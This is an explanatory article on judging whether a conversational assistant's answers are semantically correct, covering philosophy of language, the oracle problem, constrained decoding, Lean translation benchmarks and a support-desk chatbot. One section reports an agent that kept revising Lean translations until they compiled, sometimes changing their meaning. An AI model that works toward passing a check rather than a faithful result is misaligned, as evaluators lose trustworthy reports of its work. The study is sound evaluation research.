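# Assessing whether a conversational assistant's answers are semantically correct without a formal specification of meaning

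## Why an answer's form can be checked formally and its meaning cannot

A conversational assistant is a system that answers people in ordinary language. Most assistants now run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. An assistant's answer is semantically correct if it is true, addresses what the user meant to ask, and leaves out nothing the user needs. People who build or buy assistants want to know how often their answers are correct. Programs can check much of an answer's form, but assessing its correctness depends on human judgement, directly or indirectly. The methods for doing this come largely from software testing, while the reasons they are needed come largely from linguistics and the philosophy of language.

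In a constructed example, a company runs an assistant that answers employees' questions about leave. Employees may carry up to five unused days of annual leave into the next year and must take them by 31 March. They may not carry over parental leave. An employee who is expecting a child has sent several messages asking how many weeks of parental leave the company gives and how early to apply for it. The employee then types, "Can I carry my leave over?" The assistant replies, "Yes, up to five days, until 31 March." This answer is wrong because the employee was asking about parental leave, though it would be correct for annual leave.

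Suppose the company also checks the form of every reply. Each reply must come with a record of three fields (yes or no, a number of days, a date), and a program rejects any record with a missing field, a negative number or a date that is not in the calendar. Another program parses the English sentence and checks its spelling. The reply passes all these checks. "Yes, up to fifty days, until 31 March" also passes, though it is false for every type of leave the company offers. The correct answer for this employee, "No" with zero days, passes too if the date may be left blank.

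These checks concern syntax, the rules that determine which strings of symbols are well formed. Semantics concerns what well-formed expressions mean and, for a statement, the conditions under which it is true. A formal specification states required behaviour precisely enough for a program to decide whether an output meets it. The rules for the three-field record are a complete formal specification of the record's form.

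Formal specifications can sometimes capture meaning. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that identifies leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years, but 1900 is not. Because the rule depends only on the year's number, a program can check any answer the function gives.

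Part of the leave policy can also be checked formally. Employees may carry over five days of annual leave until 31 March, but no parental leave. Given the type of leave, a program can compare any reply with this rule and catch the error. But the employee typed only "my leave", so a specification that covered the question would also need a function that takes the question and the conversation so far and returns the type of leave the employee meant. Nobody has written down such a function for ordinary conversation. A language model can estimate the type of leave, often well, but someone still has to establish whether its estimate is correct.

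### Why ordinary questions have no complete specification

The first difficulty is reference. In *The Metasemantics of Contextual Sensitivity*, the philosopher Jeffrey King (2014) calls expressions "supplementives" if their conventional meaning does not by itself fix what they contribute on a given occasion. Possessives are good candidates, since "Annie's book" may be the book Annie owns or the book she wrote. So are modals such as "can". An employee who asks "Can I?" may be asking what the policy permits or what a manager will tolerate.

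King argues that when conventional meaning does not fix an expression's value, the speaker's intention is not enough to fix it either. Someone on a pier with thousands of people in view, who gestures vaguely to the north and says "She looks like a strong swimmer", may have one swimmer in mind but fail to pick her out. King therefore proposes that an object is the value of the expression if (1) the speaker intends it to be, and (2) a competent, attentive, reasonable hearer who knows the common ground of the conversation would know that the speaker intends it. He worked this out for words like "he" and "that", and argues that it extends to many other supplementives, though he leaves open whether it covers them all. If it covers possessives, "my leave" in the example refers to parental leave, because the employee meant that and the earlier messages made it plain. In that case, the assistant's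 reply is false, not just unhelpful.

This justifies the verdict but doesn't give a program a test to run, because condition (2) depends on what a reasonable hearer would know. A developer might instead use a mechanical rule that "leave" refers to whichever type of leave was mentioned last. This rule gets the example right, but it fails if the employee, after the same messages about parental leave, writes "Thanks, that's clear. It's December and I still have six days. Can I carry my leave over?" Parental leave was mentioned last, but the employee now means annual leave. The developer can add a rule about remaining days, and then another for the next case, but each rule can be relied on only for the conversations its author had in mind.

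A supplementive sometimes has no single value in context. *Felicitous Underspecification*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by King, describes his view that speakers often use supplementives this way, so that an utterance is associated with a range of candidate propositions. An employee who opened the conversation with "Can I carry my leave over?" might have had no particular type of leave in mind. A specification would then have to decide which answers are acceptable across that range, or whether the assistant should have asked for clarification.

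Vagueness is a separate difficulty. If the policy requires "reasonable notice" before a long absence, some notice periods are clearly long enough and others are clearly too short, but careful people will hesitate over those in between, and the meaning of "reasonable" doesn't supply an exact cutoff. Someone writing a specification can stipulate fourteen days, but the program then checks answers against that stipulation, which doesn't settle whether the policy requires fourteen days.

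People also convey more than the literal meaning of their sentences. If someone asks "Could you close the door?", the hearer usually closes the door rather than answering "Yes". The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice*. Grice was the first philosopher to analyse such inferences, which he called conversational implicatures. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he traced them to the cooperation that hearers expect of speakers. The employee's question is grammatically a yes-or-no question, but a bare "Yes" about annual leave would omit the limit and the deadline, which anyone planning time off wants to know. The assistant's reply also carries an implicature. Because it doesn't name a type of leave, it leads the employee to suppose that the five days belong to the leave under discussion. A reply that began "For annual leave, yes" would have been true,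 and would at least have shown the employee that something had gone wrong.

Finally, the facts change. If the company cuts the limit from five days to three in January, a reply that was true in December becomes false without any change in wording, and a specification that contains the old limit will still accept it. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that software specifications, when they exist at all, quickly fall out of date.

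### What formal semantics supplies

Parts of ordinary language can still be treated exactly. In *Universal grammar*, the logician Richard Montague (1970) denied any important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians. He thought the basic aim of semantics was to explain when a sentence is true under an interpretation and when one sentence entails another. He gave such explanations for fragments of English, which are small parts of the language with an explicit vocabulary and rules.

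The method rests on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) gives a simple example in which "walk" means the set of individuals who walk and "sing" means the set of those who sing. The grammatical rule that joins the two verbs is paired with a semantic rule that intersects the two sets. "John walks and sings" is then true exactly when John belongs to the intersection. Everyone in the intersection walks, so the sentence entails "John walks", and a program could verify every step of this derivation.

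Montague also took context into account. He defined a meaning as a function of two arguments, a possible world and a context of use. For a language whose only context-dependent words are "I" and "thou", the context can be a pair consisting of the speaker and the person addressed. Then "I am hungry", said by Jones to Smith, entails "thou art hungry", said by Smith to Jones on the same occasion. Later work extended the approach to questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one analysis treats a question as the set of propositions that its answers express, and another treats it as a division of the possibilities into mutually exclusive classes. On the second analysis, the employee's question separates the possibilities in which the employee may carry the leave over from those in which the employee may not.

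The theory takes the context as an argument and does not compute it from a transcript. Given a context in which "my leave" means parental leave, it determines what must be the case for "yes" to be true, and it does the same for annual leave, but it does not determine which leave is meant. Ambiguous sentences show the same limit. Montague's grammar derives two readings of "Every man loves a woman", one on which every man loves the same woman and one on which the women may differ, but the derivation does not determine which reading a particular speaker had in mind.

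Extending Montague's fragment to more of the language would not close the gap, although he believed that very extensive portions of natural language could be treated this way. A larger fragment assigns truth conditions to more sentences, but those truth conditions are still functions of a context that somebody has to supply. According to the encyclopedia entry, researchers who tried to extend the framework to further uses of sentences in conversation needed much more than linguistic meaning, including models of the speakers' perspectives. Truth conditions also specify only what would have to be so for "up to five days" to be true, and one has to read the current policy to find out whether it is.

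### The oracle problem

Software testers faced a version of this difficulty long before language models. They call whatever decides whether an output is right an oracle, and they call the difficulty of obtaining a reliable one the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues quote a 1982 passage in which Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable" programs, which people write to find out an answer they don't already know. An assistant is such a program for the employee who consults it, although a personnel officer with the policy and the transcript could judge the reply.

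Barr and colleagues define an oracle *D* as a partial function from what a tester does and observes to true or false, meaning that it may give no verdict in some cases. They compare it with the ground truth *G*, an ideal oracle that always gives the right verdict but that nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right, *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), and complete if it accepts everything that is right, *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*). The company's checks of form are complete, provided that every correct reply must fill in the record properly, but they are not sound, because they accept the reply about annual leave. So a failed check reveals a defect, but the content of a reply that passes may still be wrong.

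Testers who have no formal specification derive partial oracles from other sources, such as an earlier version of the program or its documentation. Developers are more likely to write documentation than a formal specification, but Barr and colleagues note that it is often partial and ambiguous because it was meant for human readers. When these sources fall short, testers rely on a person, who may know of expectations and norms that nobody has written down. Most people who assess assistants have to rely on human judgment in this way. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) lists four properties of language models that make this harder: their outputs are open-ended, a single input can have several valid responses, the responses depend heavily on context, and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. As a result, the people who label answers may disagree about which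 ones are correct.

Language models can serve as oracles or write them. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model supplied or determined the oracle for a piece of software. For each study, they asked where the verdict's authority came from, meaning what one would cite to defend a pass or a fail. The table gives their counts, with constructed counterparts for the leave reply.

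| Main source of authority | Studies | Counterpart for the leave reply |
|---|---|---|
| A description of intended behaviour | 35 | The written leave policy |
| The program's own code or existing tests | 17 | What the assistant currently replies |
| The language model's own knowledge | 17 | What a model learned in training about leave |
| Criteria that a person supplies | 7 | A personnel officer's view of the reply |
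| A separate implementation | 5 | The reply of a second assistant |
| An earlier version of the program | 2 | What the assistant replied last year |
| Crashes or malformed output | 0 | An empty or garbled reply |

Of the 35 studies in the top row, only 5 used a formal specification; 23 used natural language, such as code comments or written requirements. In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle used no external specification. That is a narrow majority, and Mughal and Bilal concede that a few studies missed in screening could turn it into a minority. In the first version of their review, which covered 54 studies, 28 used a specification and 26 needed none. The review covers models that test software and excludes tests of language models, so its figures do not describe the assessment of assistants, although the distinction behind them still applies.

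This applies in particular to "LLM-as-a-judge", which means asking a language model whether an output is right. Mughal and Bilal point out that the phrase names a mechanism but gives no reason to trust the verdict. Among the 22 studies that used the mechanism, the verdict was based on a specification in 8, the model's own knowledge in 9, criteria from a person in 3, existing code in one and an earlier version in one. Suppose someone asks a model to judge the reply about carrying leave over. With the policy and the whole conversation, the model has grounds on which it could fail the reply. With the policy and only the last question, it has a clause about annual leave that matches the reply perfectly. With neither, it has only what it learned in training about other companies' rules. All three arrangements are LLM-as-a-judge. Mughal and Bilal present their ranking of sources as a conceptual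 claim about what a verdict can be based on, not as a measurement of error rates. A model judging from its own knowledge may therefore well be right, but if it is wrong, the verdict may not show it.

Four terms cover most of what evaluators use in place of a specification. A rater is a person who judges answers for an evaluation. A reference answer is one that somebody has accepted in advance as correct, for comparison with the assistant's. A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. A judge model is a language model that rates another model's answers. Judging an answer still requires deciding what "my leave" meant. A rater decides this when reading the transcript, and whoever writes a reference answer decides it when writing, but if a judge model rates the answer, no person may ever have decided it.

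### Correctness and groundedness

Developers often give an assistant documents to answer from, and an answer is grounded if those documents support it. Groundedness is different from correctness, but evaluators may be inclined to use it as a substitute because it is easier to test. They only have to compare the answer with the documents, without finding out anything about the world.

In the running example, the reply has support because the policy contains a clause that allows employees to carry over five days until 31 March, but it is still the wrong answer to the employee's question. A reply can also be correct without support. Suppose the assistant had received only the clause on annual leave and had replied, "No, you can't carry over parental leave." That reply would have been true and relevant, but nothing in the supplied text would have supported it. An evaluator has reason to record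 the lack of support, since the employee could not show the source to a manager who disagreed, but recording the reply as false would be an error.

An answer that the policy supports can also be incomplete. The assistant might tell the employee with six days left in December, "Yes, you can carry over annual leave." This is true, and the policy supports it. But the employee would then lose one day at the end of the year, because the limit is five, and the other five after 31 March, because the answer didn't mention the deadline.

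## Running the formal checks and measuring what they miss

Evaluators of assistants commonly use four kinds of formal check: parsing, schema validation, type checking and execution against tests. They run here from weakest to strongest. In the leave example, the company might store its three-field record as JSON, a text format for data made up of named fields. The record for the assistant's wrong reply would be:

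`{"answer": "yes", "days": 5, "until": "2027-03-31"}`

A parser checks that the text is well-formed JSON, with matching quotation marks and closed brackets. If the text passes, another program can read the record. The parser doesn't check the contents, so `{"colour": "blue"}` also passes.

The company's rules for its record are a schema, which is a formal specification of a record's fields and the values each may take. A pass guarantees that the record follows those rules. The company could add a maximum of five days, which would stop the fifty-day reply, or a rule that "no" requires zero days, but the wrong record above satisfies both. A fourth field for the type of leave would not catch the error either, because an assistant that had misread the question would fill in "annual".

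Type checking applies to programs and formal mathematics. It guarantees that the parts fit together, so a function that expects a date never receives a number of days. If the assistant wrote a short program to calculate how much leave an employee may carry over, a type checker could catch an attempt to add two dates together, but not a lookup in the wrong row of the policy.

Execution against tests means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with expected ones. A wrong value can make a test fail. For example, for an employee with six unused days, the program should return 5 for annual leave and 0 for parental leave. The guarantee covers only the tested inputs, and it holds only if the expected outputs are correct.

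### Constrained decoding

Developers can prevent most schema failures by enforcing the schema while the model writes. A language model produces one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a piece of software called the decoder picks one. Constrained decoding limits what the decoder may pick. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, compares two tools that do this, Outlines and XGrammar. They differ in detail but follow the same steps:

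1. Before the model starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar or a state machine, which determines what may follow any valid beginning.
2. At each step, the software finds the tokens that the grammar allows after the text so far.
3. It masks all other tokens, so that the decoder cannot pick them.
4. The decoder picks from the remaining tokens according to the model's own probabilities. The software updates its place in the grammar, and the cycle repeats until the record is complete.

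In the leave record, the grammar allows only "yes" or "no" in the answer field. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, "no" 0.2, and words such as "maybe" the remaining 0.1. Masking the malformed options raises "yes" to 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and "no" to about 0.22. The wrong answer, "yes", is still three and a half times as likely as the right one.

Chavan tested five small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on 14 tasks. Without constraints, four of the models produced valid output between 78.6% and 92.9% of the time, and the fifth always did. With constraints, all five reached 100%. The constraints also removed some content errors. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and when the grammar forced them to write numbers, the numbers were right.

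Other errors remained on a task that required two function calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. Another model produced both calls under XGrammar and received full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan's score for function calls checked whether the required parameters were present, so the measure of correctness on this task was partly a check of form.

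### What enforcing a schema does to accuracy

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured validity and correctness separately on tool calls, in which a model chooses a function and fills in its arguments. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid calls from Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but the share with the expected function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy. Verma suggests that Qwen3-8B's gain in correct calls came from calls that had the right content but invalid formatting, though the book does not report the item-by-item changes that would confirm this.

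A model can also make a valid call when it should make none. When no available function suited the request, Qwen3-8B correctly made no call 91.5% of the time, and Mistral-7B only 46.0%. The two had similar accuracy on ordinary requests, so neither checking validity nor measuring accuracy on those requests would have revealed the difference.

Enforcement can also make answers worse. On 200 school mathematics problems, Verma compared asking for JSON in the prompt with forcing the decoder to produce it. Forcing the output lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 95.1% to 93.9% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 80.5% to 55.2%. Ray (2026) suggests in *The Constraint Tax* that this happens in small models because they may need to write out intermediate steps, and a strict schema leaves little room for those steps.

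In Ray's main experiment, three small models attempted 1,000 synthetic problems in each of five output modes. Enforcing a schema, rather than only requesting JSON in the prompt, raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The loss was much smaller for a program that can use only valid records, because many of the correct answers in the prompt-only mode came in unusable JSON. The share of outputs that were both valid and correct fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. The share that were valid but wrong changed more, rising from 49.5% to 88.9%. A parser can reject a malformed record and trigger a retry, but it will accept a well-formed record with a wrong value.

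In a second experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid, both when the prompt asked for JSON and when the decoder enforced the same schema, but 91.5% were correct with prompting and only 48.0% with enforcement. One request was for a 30-minute meeting with someone called Leo, and the entry had the right date, time, attendee and topic but a length of 180 minutes. A stricter schema would hardly have helped, since some meetings do last three hours. Of the 104 incorrect entries under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. This pattern suggests a problem specific to this model with this schema, so the 43.5-point drop in accuracy is a poor guide to how much enforcement would affect other systems.

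However, one of the three models in Ray's main experiment, SmolLM2, did better under the enforced schema because it was so bad at producing JSON unaided. Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem freely and then converting its answer into the required format. In a smaller trial with four models, this gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% when the schema was enforced from the start. The leave assistant could likewise write its reply first and then fill in the record, but a reply that mistook the type of leave would still produce a wrong record.

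These losses come from small models. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six much larger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on extracting data from 35 PDFs into JSON. Human annotators spent 67.9 hours preparing the correct records. On sports results, 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Strict scoring explains some of that gap, because a field holding a nested list of athletes could fail because of its structure even when most of its values were right.

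Ferguson and colleagues then repeated all 210 extractions with the providers' structured output modes, which use constrained decoding. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, though constrained decoding is supposed to guarantee validity. Much of the fall came from schemas that the providers' software rejected. Every provider rejected the résumé schema, for example, which had produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts when it was part of the prompt. The effect on accuracy was mixed. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements dropped from 86.9% to 70.0%, but its pass rate on research papers rose from zero to 32.3%, and GPT-5.2 improved on both. Developers therefore need to measure the effect for each model and schema they use.

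### Beyond Compilation: well-typed statements with the wrong meaning

Mathematics is the clearest case because its formal checks are unusually powerful. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. Before Lean can verify a proof of a textbook theorem, someone has to translate the theorem into Lean's formal language. Lean compiles the translation if it is well formed and well typed, but it cannot check whether the translation expresses what the textbook's author meant.

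Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had models translate 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. The models had to translate only the statements, with a placeholder where each proof would go. There were no reference translations, and one theorem can have several faithful versions in Lean. The researchers therefore accepted a translation if it compiled and two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness:

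accepted = compiles ∧ (GPT-5.2's grade ≥ 9) ∧ (Gemini-2.5-Pro's grade ≥ 9)

The second judge added little independent evidence, since Gemini-2.5-Pro also accepted 98.7% of the translations GPT-5.2 accepted. The support for the rule comes from human audits, which found that it rarely accepts a mistranslation but rejects some faithful translations. The main system studied, an agent built on GPT-5.2, could request a draft translation, search Lean's mathematical library and read Lean's error messages. One expert examined 70 of its translations that both judges had accepted and confirmed 67 as faithful. Three blinded reviewers examined all 67 of its translations that had compiled but failed the rule, and by majority verdict judged 54 to be mistranslations and 13 to be faithful. The same reviewers assessed a different system, Aristotle, on a random sample of statements, and their majority verdict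 matched the rule on 54 of 59 outputs (91.5%).

The agent's translations compiled for 198 of the 227 statements (87.2%), but only 131 (57.7%) met the acceptance rule. Mistranslations confirmed by the human majority account for 23.8 points of the 29.5-point gap. One such mistranslation came from an exercise that asks for a proof that a nonempty set *G* of real *n* × *n* matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. In ordinary mathematics, the mention of inverses implies that every matrix in *G* has one. Lean's library instead defines an inverse for every matrix and sets it to zero when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions in the translation, because zero times zero is zero and the "inverse" of zero is zero. But this set does not contain the identity, so the translated statement is false.

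Lean accepted that translation because every term in it has the right type. The three human reviewers also found it hard to judge, giving it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave it 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

Zhang and colleagues also switched the agent's tools on and off to see where the gap came from. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 passed the rule. With Lean's error messages as its only tool, 203 compiled and 127 passed. The error messages nearly tripled the number of translations that passed, but the number that compiled and failed the rule rose from 9 to 76. The agent could repair a translation until Lean stopped reporting errors, and some of the repairs changed the meaning. Statements that needed many repairs were probably harder to translate, which may account for part of the increase.

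The results were very different for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which translated each statement in one attempt without tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for these two models.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected | Translation errors among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 198 | 131 | 67 | 54 |
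| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 29 | 3 |

Only 4 of the 54 rejected translations from the newer models contained translation errors. In most of the others, GPT-5.2 had misjudged a faithful translation, and the rest involved a defective textbook statement. In one case, GPT-5.2 scored one model's translation 10 and the other model's identical translation 2. When a system makes few errors, the judge's mistakes can account for most of the rejections.

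Human reviewers counted the errors in the last column for the agent, and two AI models counted them for the other systems. The AI review used Claude Opus 5.5, which therefore assessed its own translations, and it missed about one error in six on outputs that people had already labelled. Some of the review's conclusions do not depend on trusting it. GPT-5.2 had given different verdicts to the two translations in each of nine pairs, and Lean proved that the translations in each pair were equivalent. Nobody reviewed the translations accepted from the newer models, so those models' total error rate is unknown.

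### ShadowBench: testing meaning with auxiliary theorems

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, tried to replace the judge with further checks in Lean. Their benchmark contains 178 problems at postgraduate to research level, and for each one a system must produce both a formal statement and its proof. Let *T* be the Lean statement that experts have approved as the correct translation, and *T′* the statement that the system produces. The researchers prepare a set of simpler statements called shadows, *S*₁ to *S*ₙ, which together are equivalent to *T*. A generated theorem passes if it compiles and Lean can verify two things:

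- forward: *T′* implies every shadow;
- backward: the shadows together imply *T′*.

If both hold, *T′* is equivalent to *T*. A constructed example for the leave policy is the sentence "employees may carry over five days of annual leave, and those days expire after 31 March", with each half as a shadow. A reply that omits the deadline does not imply the second shadow, so it fails the forward check. A reply that gives both facts and adds that parental leave also carries over passes the forward check but fails the backward one, because the shadows do not imply the addition. Lean can verify implications between formal statements, but no program does this reliably for ordinary sentences.

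The strongest system in the study, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, produced theorems that compiled for 61.8% of the problems, and 11.2% passed the shadow test. Two experts also judged the compiled outputs of six other configurations, and the test agreed with them 98.8% of the time. This agreement rate makes the test look a little better than it is, because only 17.8% of those outputs were correct, so a test that rejected everything would have agreed about 82% of the time. It is more informative that the experts considered every output the test passed to be correct, and that the test passed 93% of the outputs they considered correct.

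Logical equivalence alone is too weak a criterion. Any two proved theorems imply each other, because an implication holds whenever its conclusion is true, so a strong enough prover could show that a correct but irrelevant theorem is equivalent to *T*. The shadow test can distinguish such a theorem from *T* because it relies mostly on short proofs prepared in advance, which work only if the generated statement closely resembles the intended one.

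The method still needs experts. Five mathematicians reviewed the benchmark's content, and annotators checked that each reference statement matched the theorem in prose. A language model drafted the shadows, and Lean confirmed that the first draft was complete for 85% of the problems. An expert guided the revisions for the other 15%. Constructing the checks took about ten minutes per problem on average, and evaluators can reuse them on any number of outputs. But Lean confirms only that the shadows match *T*, so people have to decide whether *T* matches the theorem in prose, and they can get this wrong. Han and colleagues withdrew one problem after finding an error in its reference statement.

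The gap also depends heavily on the material. When Han and colleagues applied the same method to ProofNet, an undergraduate benchmark with shorter statements, the share of outputs that compiled exceeded the share that passed by only 2.1 percentage points on average. A low rate of hidden errors on simple questions is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on complicated ones.

### Tests that reject correct work

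The checks so far have let wrong outputs through, but tests can also fail correct ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real issues in open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue description and the project's code, and its solution passes if it satisfies tests the model cannot see. Before the set's release in 2024, three experts reviewed each candidate task to remove unfair tasks.

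*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to write a program that reads type hints from Python code. Its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed immediately.

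In a further 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description had left out. For example, the original fix for one task dealt with three problems in a mathematical function. The tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

The audit concentrated on tasks that o3 had trouble with, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found number about 82, or 16% of the 500, and OpenAI did not audit the tasks outside its sample. Even so, the flaws matter most when comparing strong models, because those models have already solved the easier tasks. The flaws also give an advantage to models that have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible from their descriptions. On one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter name that the tests required but the description did not specify. The model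 had recalled the name from the project's later release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, based on a similar audit, that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Some of its tests were too strict, and others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. In Barr and colleagues' terms for oracles, a test suite can be both incomplete and unsound.

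A test for the leave assistant could easily have both faults. If it searched replies for "up to five days", it would reject "a maximum of 5 days" and accept "up to five days" in reply to a question about parental leave. To accept other wordings without accepting false answers, the evaluator needs a way to recognise ordinary-language answers that mean the same thing.

### Reporting validity and correctness separately

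Evaluators should report the number of valid outputs and the number of correct outputs separately, as Ray recommends and as Zhang and colleagues also do. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) reports both for translations of graduate-level mathematics into Lean, and the two figures rank the systems differently. On theorems, examples and exercises, Kimina 7B's translations compiled most often, at 27.3%, but only 2.3% both compiled and were faithful. For Goedel 8B, 20.3% compiled and 7.1% both compiled and were faithful. The model that judged faithfulness had agreed with human labels on only 75% of a sample of such statements, so the exact faithfulness figures are uncertain.

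The correctness figure also needs a stated denominator. In ExtractBench, 72.9% of fields were right among the valid outputs, but only 4.6% were right when invalid outputs counted as failures. The difference arose mainly because no model produced a valid record for the financial reports, whose schema had 369 fields. The higher figure shows a developer how well the models read documents they can handle, but a developer who has to process every document needs the lower one.

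Ray also counts outputs that are valid but wrong, since these failures reach users unnoticed. Suppose the leave assistant gives 1,000 replies. Of these, 980 have valid records and 760 are correct, and 5 of the correct replies have invalid records. The company should report 98.0% valid, 76.0% correct and 22.5% valid but wrong. If it then enforces the schema and the answers stay the same, validity rises to 100%, correctness remains at 76.0%, and the valid-but-wrong share rises to 24.0%.

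## Deciding what will count as a correct answer

Before evaluators can count correct replies, they need criteria that different people can apply to the same reply. "This answer makes sense" is too loose, because the assistant's reply about leave makes sense to anyone who reads only the employee's last message. Evaluators can find better criteria by studying which answers experienced people already accept and reject, and why.

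### Three requirements from a support desk

AFAS, a Dutch business software company, received almost 112,000 support questions in 2023. Its chatbot finds relevant help documents and drafts an answer from them, and a support employee checks the draft before a customer sees it. In *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?*, Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi (2024) set out to learn what the employees were checking for and to automate part of the checking.

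They began with about 500 answers that employees had accepted or rejected, with a short reason for each rejection. Lassche also spent a working day with an employee who had 12 years' experience, watching decisions and discussing them. The researchers grouped the reasons into themes, compared these with earlier literature, and arrived at three requirements for a correct answer:

- truthfulness: everything in the answer is true;
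- relatedness: the answer fits the question and the customer's situation;
- completeness: the answer includes all the relevant information and solutions.

These correspond closely to the three parts of semantic correctness, and rating them separately helps a company find what is wrong with an answer. A rater who only compares the leave reply with the policy may pass it, but one who must also judge relatedness has to consider which kind of leave the employee meant.

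Lassche and colleagues automated only the assessment of truthfulness, reasoning that an untrue answer can do harm, whereas a customer can ask a follow-up question about an incomplete one. Employees rated answers from 1 (very untrue) to 5 (very true). The researchers used 79 rated answers for development and collected another 154 a few weeks later for testing.

Lassche then built a decision tree, a series of questions that lead to a verdict, by working through the development answers one at a time. Whenever the tree gave a wrong verdict, Lassche added or changed a question and rechecked the earlier answers. Lassche did not know the software, so the tree relied on the customer's question, the chatbot's answer and the retrieved documents, which are also what an automatic check would have. In one example, a user asks what error 404 means, and the chatbot answers that the user is not allowed to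 see the page. The tree handles this in three steps:

1. Does the answer contradict itself? It does not, so the check continues.
2. Does the answer concern an error? It does, so the next question is about errors.
3. Is it the error that the user asked about? It is not, because "not allowed" describes error 403, while 404 means that the server cannot find the page. The answer is untrue.

A person can follow these steps easily, but the answer never mentions the number 403, so a program that only compared error numbers would miss the mistake. The researchers had to replace the tree's questions with features a program could compute from the text. One feature checks whether every button and menu item in the answer appears in the documents. Others detect company-specific terms or instructions that closely match a guide in the documentation. An answer with a non-existent button or menu item scores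 1, and an answer with a matching guide scores 5. Otherwise the program adds up the features with equal weight. It scores only answers to yes-or-no questions and requests for instructions, which made up 58% of the development set.

In Dutch, the rank correlation between the scores and the employees' ratings was 0.45 on the development answers but only 0.28 on the test answers (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking, and 0 none). The drop suggests that the researchers had fitted the features too closely to the first 79 answers. When they translated the text into English, for which language software works better, the correlation on the test answers was 0.37.

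The program gave its lowest score to 55% of the test answers that employees had rated 1. The published percentages fit either 6 out of 11 such answers or 12 out of 22, so the true detection rate could be quite different. The program also gave its top score to 18% of these very untrue answers, which matters because AFAS wants to send some answers to customers without a human check. Lassche and colleagues estimate that this could save about 15,000 working hours a year. Fransen (2026) repeats the figure in *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers* for the University of Groningen. The estimate is based on the share of fully true answers that the program could release, and does not account for the consequences of releasing untrue ones.

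The employees' habits were useful for setting requirements but less useful for writing automatic rules. The features describe what true answers at AFAS usually look like, but an untrue answer can have the same features. For example, an answer may be right in general but wrong for a nursing organisation subject to different laws. An experienced employee may know this even if the retrieved documents don't mention it. The ratings may also explain some of the weak correlation, since only one employee rated each answer, and relatedness and completeness influenced ratings meant to measure only truthfulness.

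### From requirements to a rubric

A rater judging "relatedness" must still work out what a particular question requires, whereas a rubric states it explicitly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. Raters give one overall verdict with a holistic rubric, score each of several dimensions with an analytic rubric, and answer a series of yes-or-no questions with an atomic rubric. A single verdict is quick to give, but it doesn't show why two raters differ or what a developer should fix.

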